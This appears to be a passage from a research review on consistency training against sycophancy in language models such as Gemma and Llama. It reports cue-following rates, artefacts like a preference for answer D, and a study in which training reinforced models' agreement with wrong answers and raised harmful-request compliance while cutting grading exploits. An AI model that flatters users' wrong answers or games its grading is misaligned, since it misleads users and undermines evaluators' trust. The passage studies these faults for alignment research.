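Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The only cue was a user's suggested answer, placed before the question. The table shows how often, in percent, a wrong cue changed a correct answer to the cued one.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five untrained cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five untrained cues |
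|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Part of RMCT's lead over BCT on Gemma comes from a preference for the answer D. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54 percent of clean questions, and a model that favors one letter will seldom follow cues toward the others. When the researchers compared the trained model with an untrained one shifted toward the same letters, RMCT's advantage over BCT on untrained cues nearly vanished. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

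BCT left Llama's average unchanged, but the model followed planted earlier answers less often (58 percent, down from 75) and inserted arguments more often (74 percent, up from 51). On Gemma, a control run on the model's own answers to clean prompts reduced following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. On Llama, the control increased cue-following.

The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong by itself and added either a correct suggestion or a wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma followed the correct suggestions 62 percent of the time and the wrong ones 57 percent. After BCT, it followed them 6 and 5 percent of the time. RMCT cut Llama's rates from 58 and 56 percent to 5 percent each. With all four methods, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

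Some of this loss is hard to avoid. A model that can't answer a question by itself will struggle to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one, and ignoring suggestions is sensible if most are wrong, as 80 percent were in training. But if real users are right more often than the suggestions in training were, the trained model will miss correct answers that the original would have accepted.

Using BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was right didn't solve the problem. The model kept more of its response to correct cues but also resisted wrong ones less.

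This may be because training mainly weakens a general route from cues to answers, which would reduce the influence of right and wrong cues together. After training, most of the remaining influence still passed through the attention heads that carry cues to the answer, described in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent.

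The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. On Llama, ACT reduced how often the model followed wrong cues by 93 percent when the cue came before the question, as in training, but by only 7 percent when it came at the end of the prompt. BCT produced a 72 percent reduction when the cue came first, but made the model 21 percent more likely to follow a cue placed at the end. RMCT generalized best, with reductions of 97 and 62 percent. Moving a cue is a small change compared with switching to another kind of cue, so these results are strong evidence that some of these methods taught the model something narrow.

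Varying the cue's position during training made BCT more effective for cues at the end of the prompt, where it removed 55 percent, but less effective for cues at the start, where it removed 38 percent. The model still learned to ignore correct cues.

### Reinforcing faults the model already has

Most consistency methods take their targets from the model's own responses, so they can reinforce errors the model makes consistently. Flip-Flop Consistency had this problem on WiC, where nearly all the majority labels it trained on were poor. To study the problem, Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods to the 108 faulty models this produced.

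The table shows how BCT and ACT changed the rate of each fault in the smaller models, in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow harmful data | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +18.8 | +10.0 |

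The last row is the most worrying, because researchers developed BCT and ACT partly to reduce this kind of agreement. Africa and Mani point out that earlier experiments began with models that usually responded well to clean prompts. Their own models already had the fault, so the targets taken from clean prompts often contained it too. The failure is clearer for ACT, which reduced the fault in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for BCT.

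One hypothesis is that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens erratic ones. When models agreed with the user, they followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, but their attempts to exploit grading varied widely. In a comparison of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, the output distributions differed about ten times as much for grading exploits as for agreement.

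A control run complicates this explanation. Fine-tuning the models on one of their own responses to each prompt, with no selection or comparison, also reduced grading exploits, by 7 points on average. It didn't increase agreement with wrong answers, but having the models revise their drafts before training on them increased that agreement by 8 points. Part of the benefit for erratic faults may therefore be unrelated to consistency, while the harm does seem to depend on how the method chooses or revises its targets.

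The danger is smaller for models that have already had instruction tuning. Consistency training raised agreement with wrong answers by 20 points on average in the Llama models without instruction tuning, but the average change was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions. Compliance with harmful requests also rose after consistency training, which a test limited to the fault under study would have missed. On a separate test scored from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

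### Recording more than consistency

A transfer test should measure accuracy and also record how often the model picks each option, which would show whether it has started to favor option D.

The evaluation should also record whether responses mention the cues that influenced them, for untrained cues as well as trained ones. Having the model answer each prompt many times would separate a cue's influence from answers that change by chance. The person or model reading the responses shouldn't know which cue the prompt contained. But Imran and colleagues counted even oblique references as disclosure, and someone who doesn't know which cue to look for might miss those.

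The test also needs prompt changes that should alter the answer. Suppose two users ask how far a train travels in two hours at 60 kilometers per hour. One adds "I think it's 160", and the other adds "Sorry, I meant 80 kilometers per hour". Both additions suggest 160, but only the correction should change the model's answer. For each family of changes left out of training, researchers could report how often the answer changes when it shouldn't and how often it changes when it should. If training lowers both rates by the same amount, the model has become less responsive to what users add, without learning which additions to ignore.
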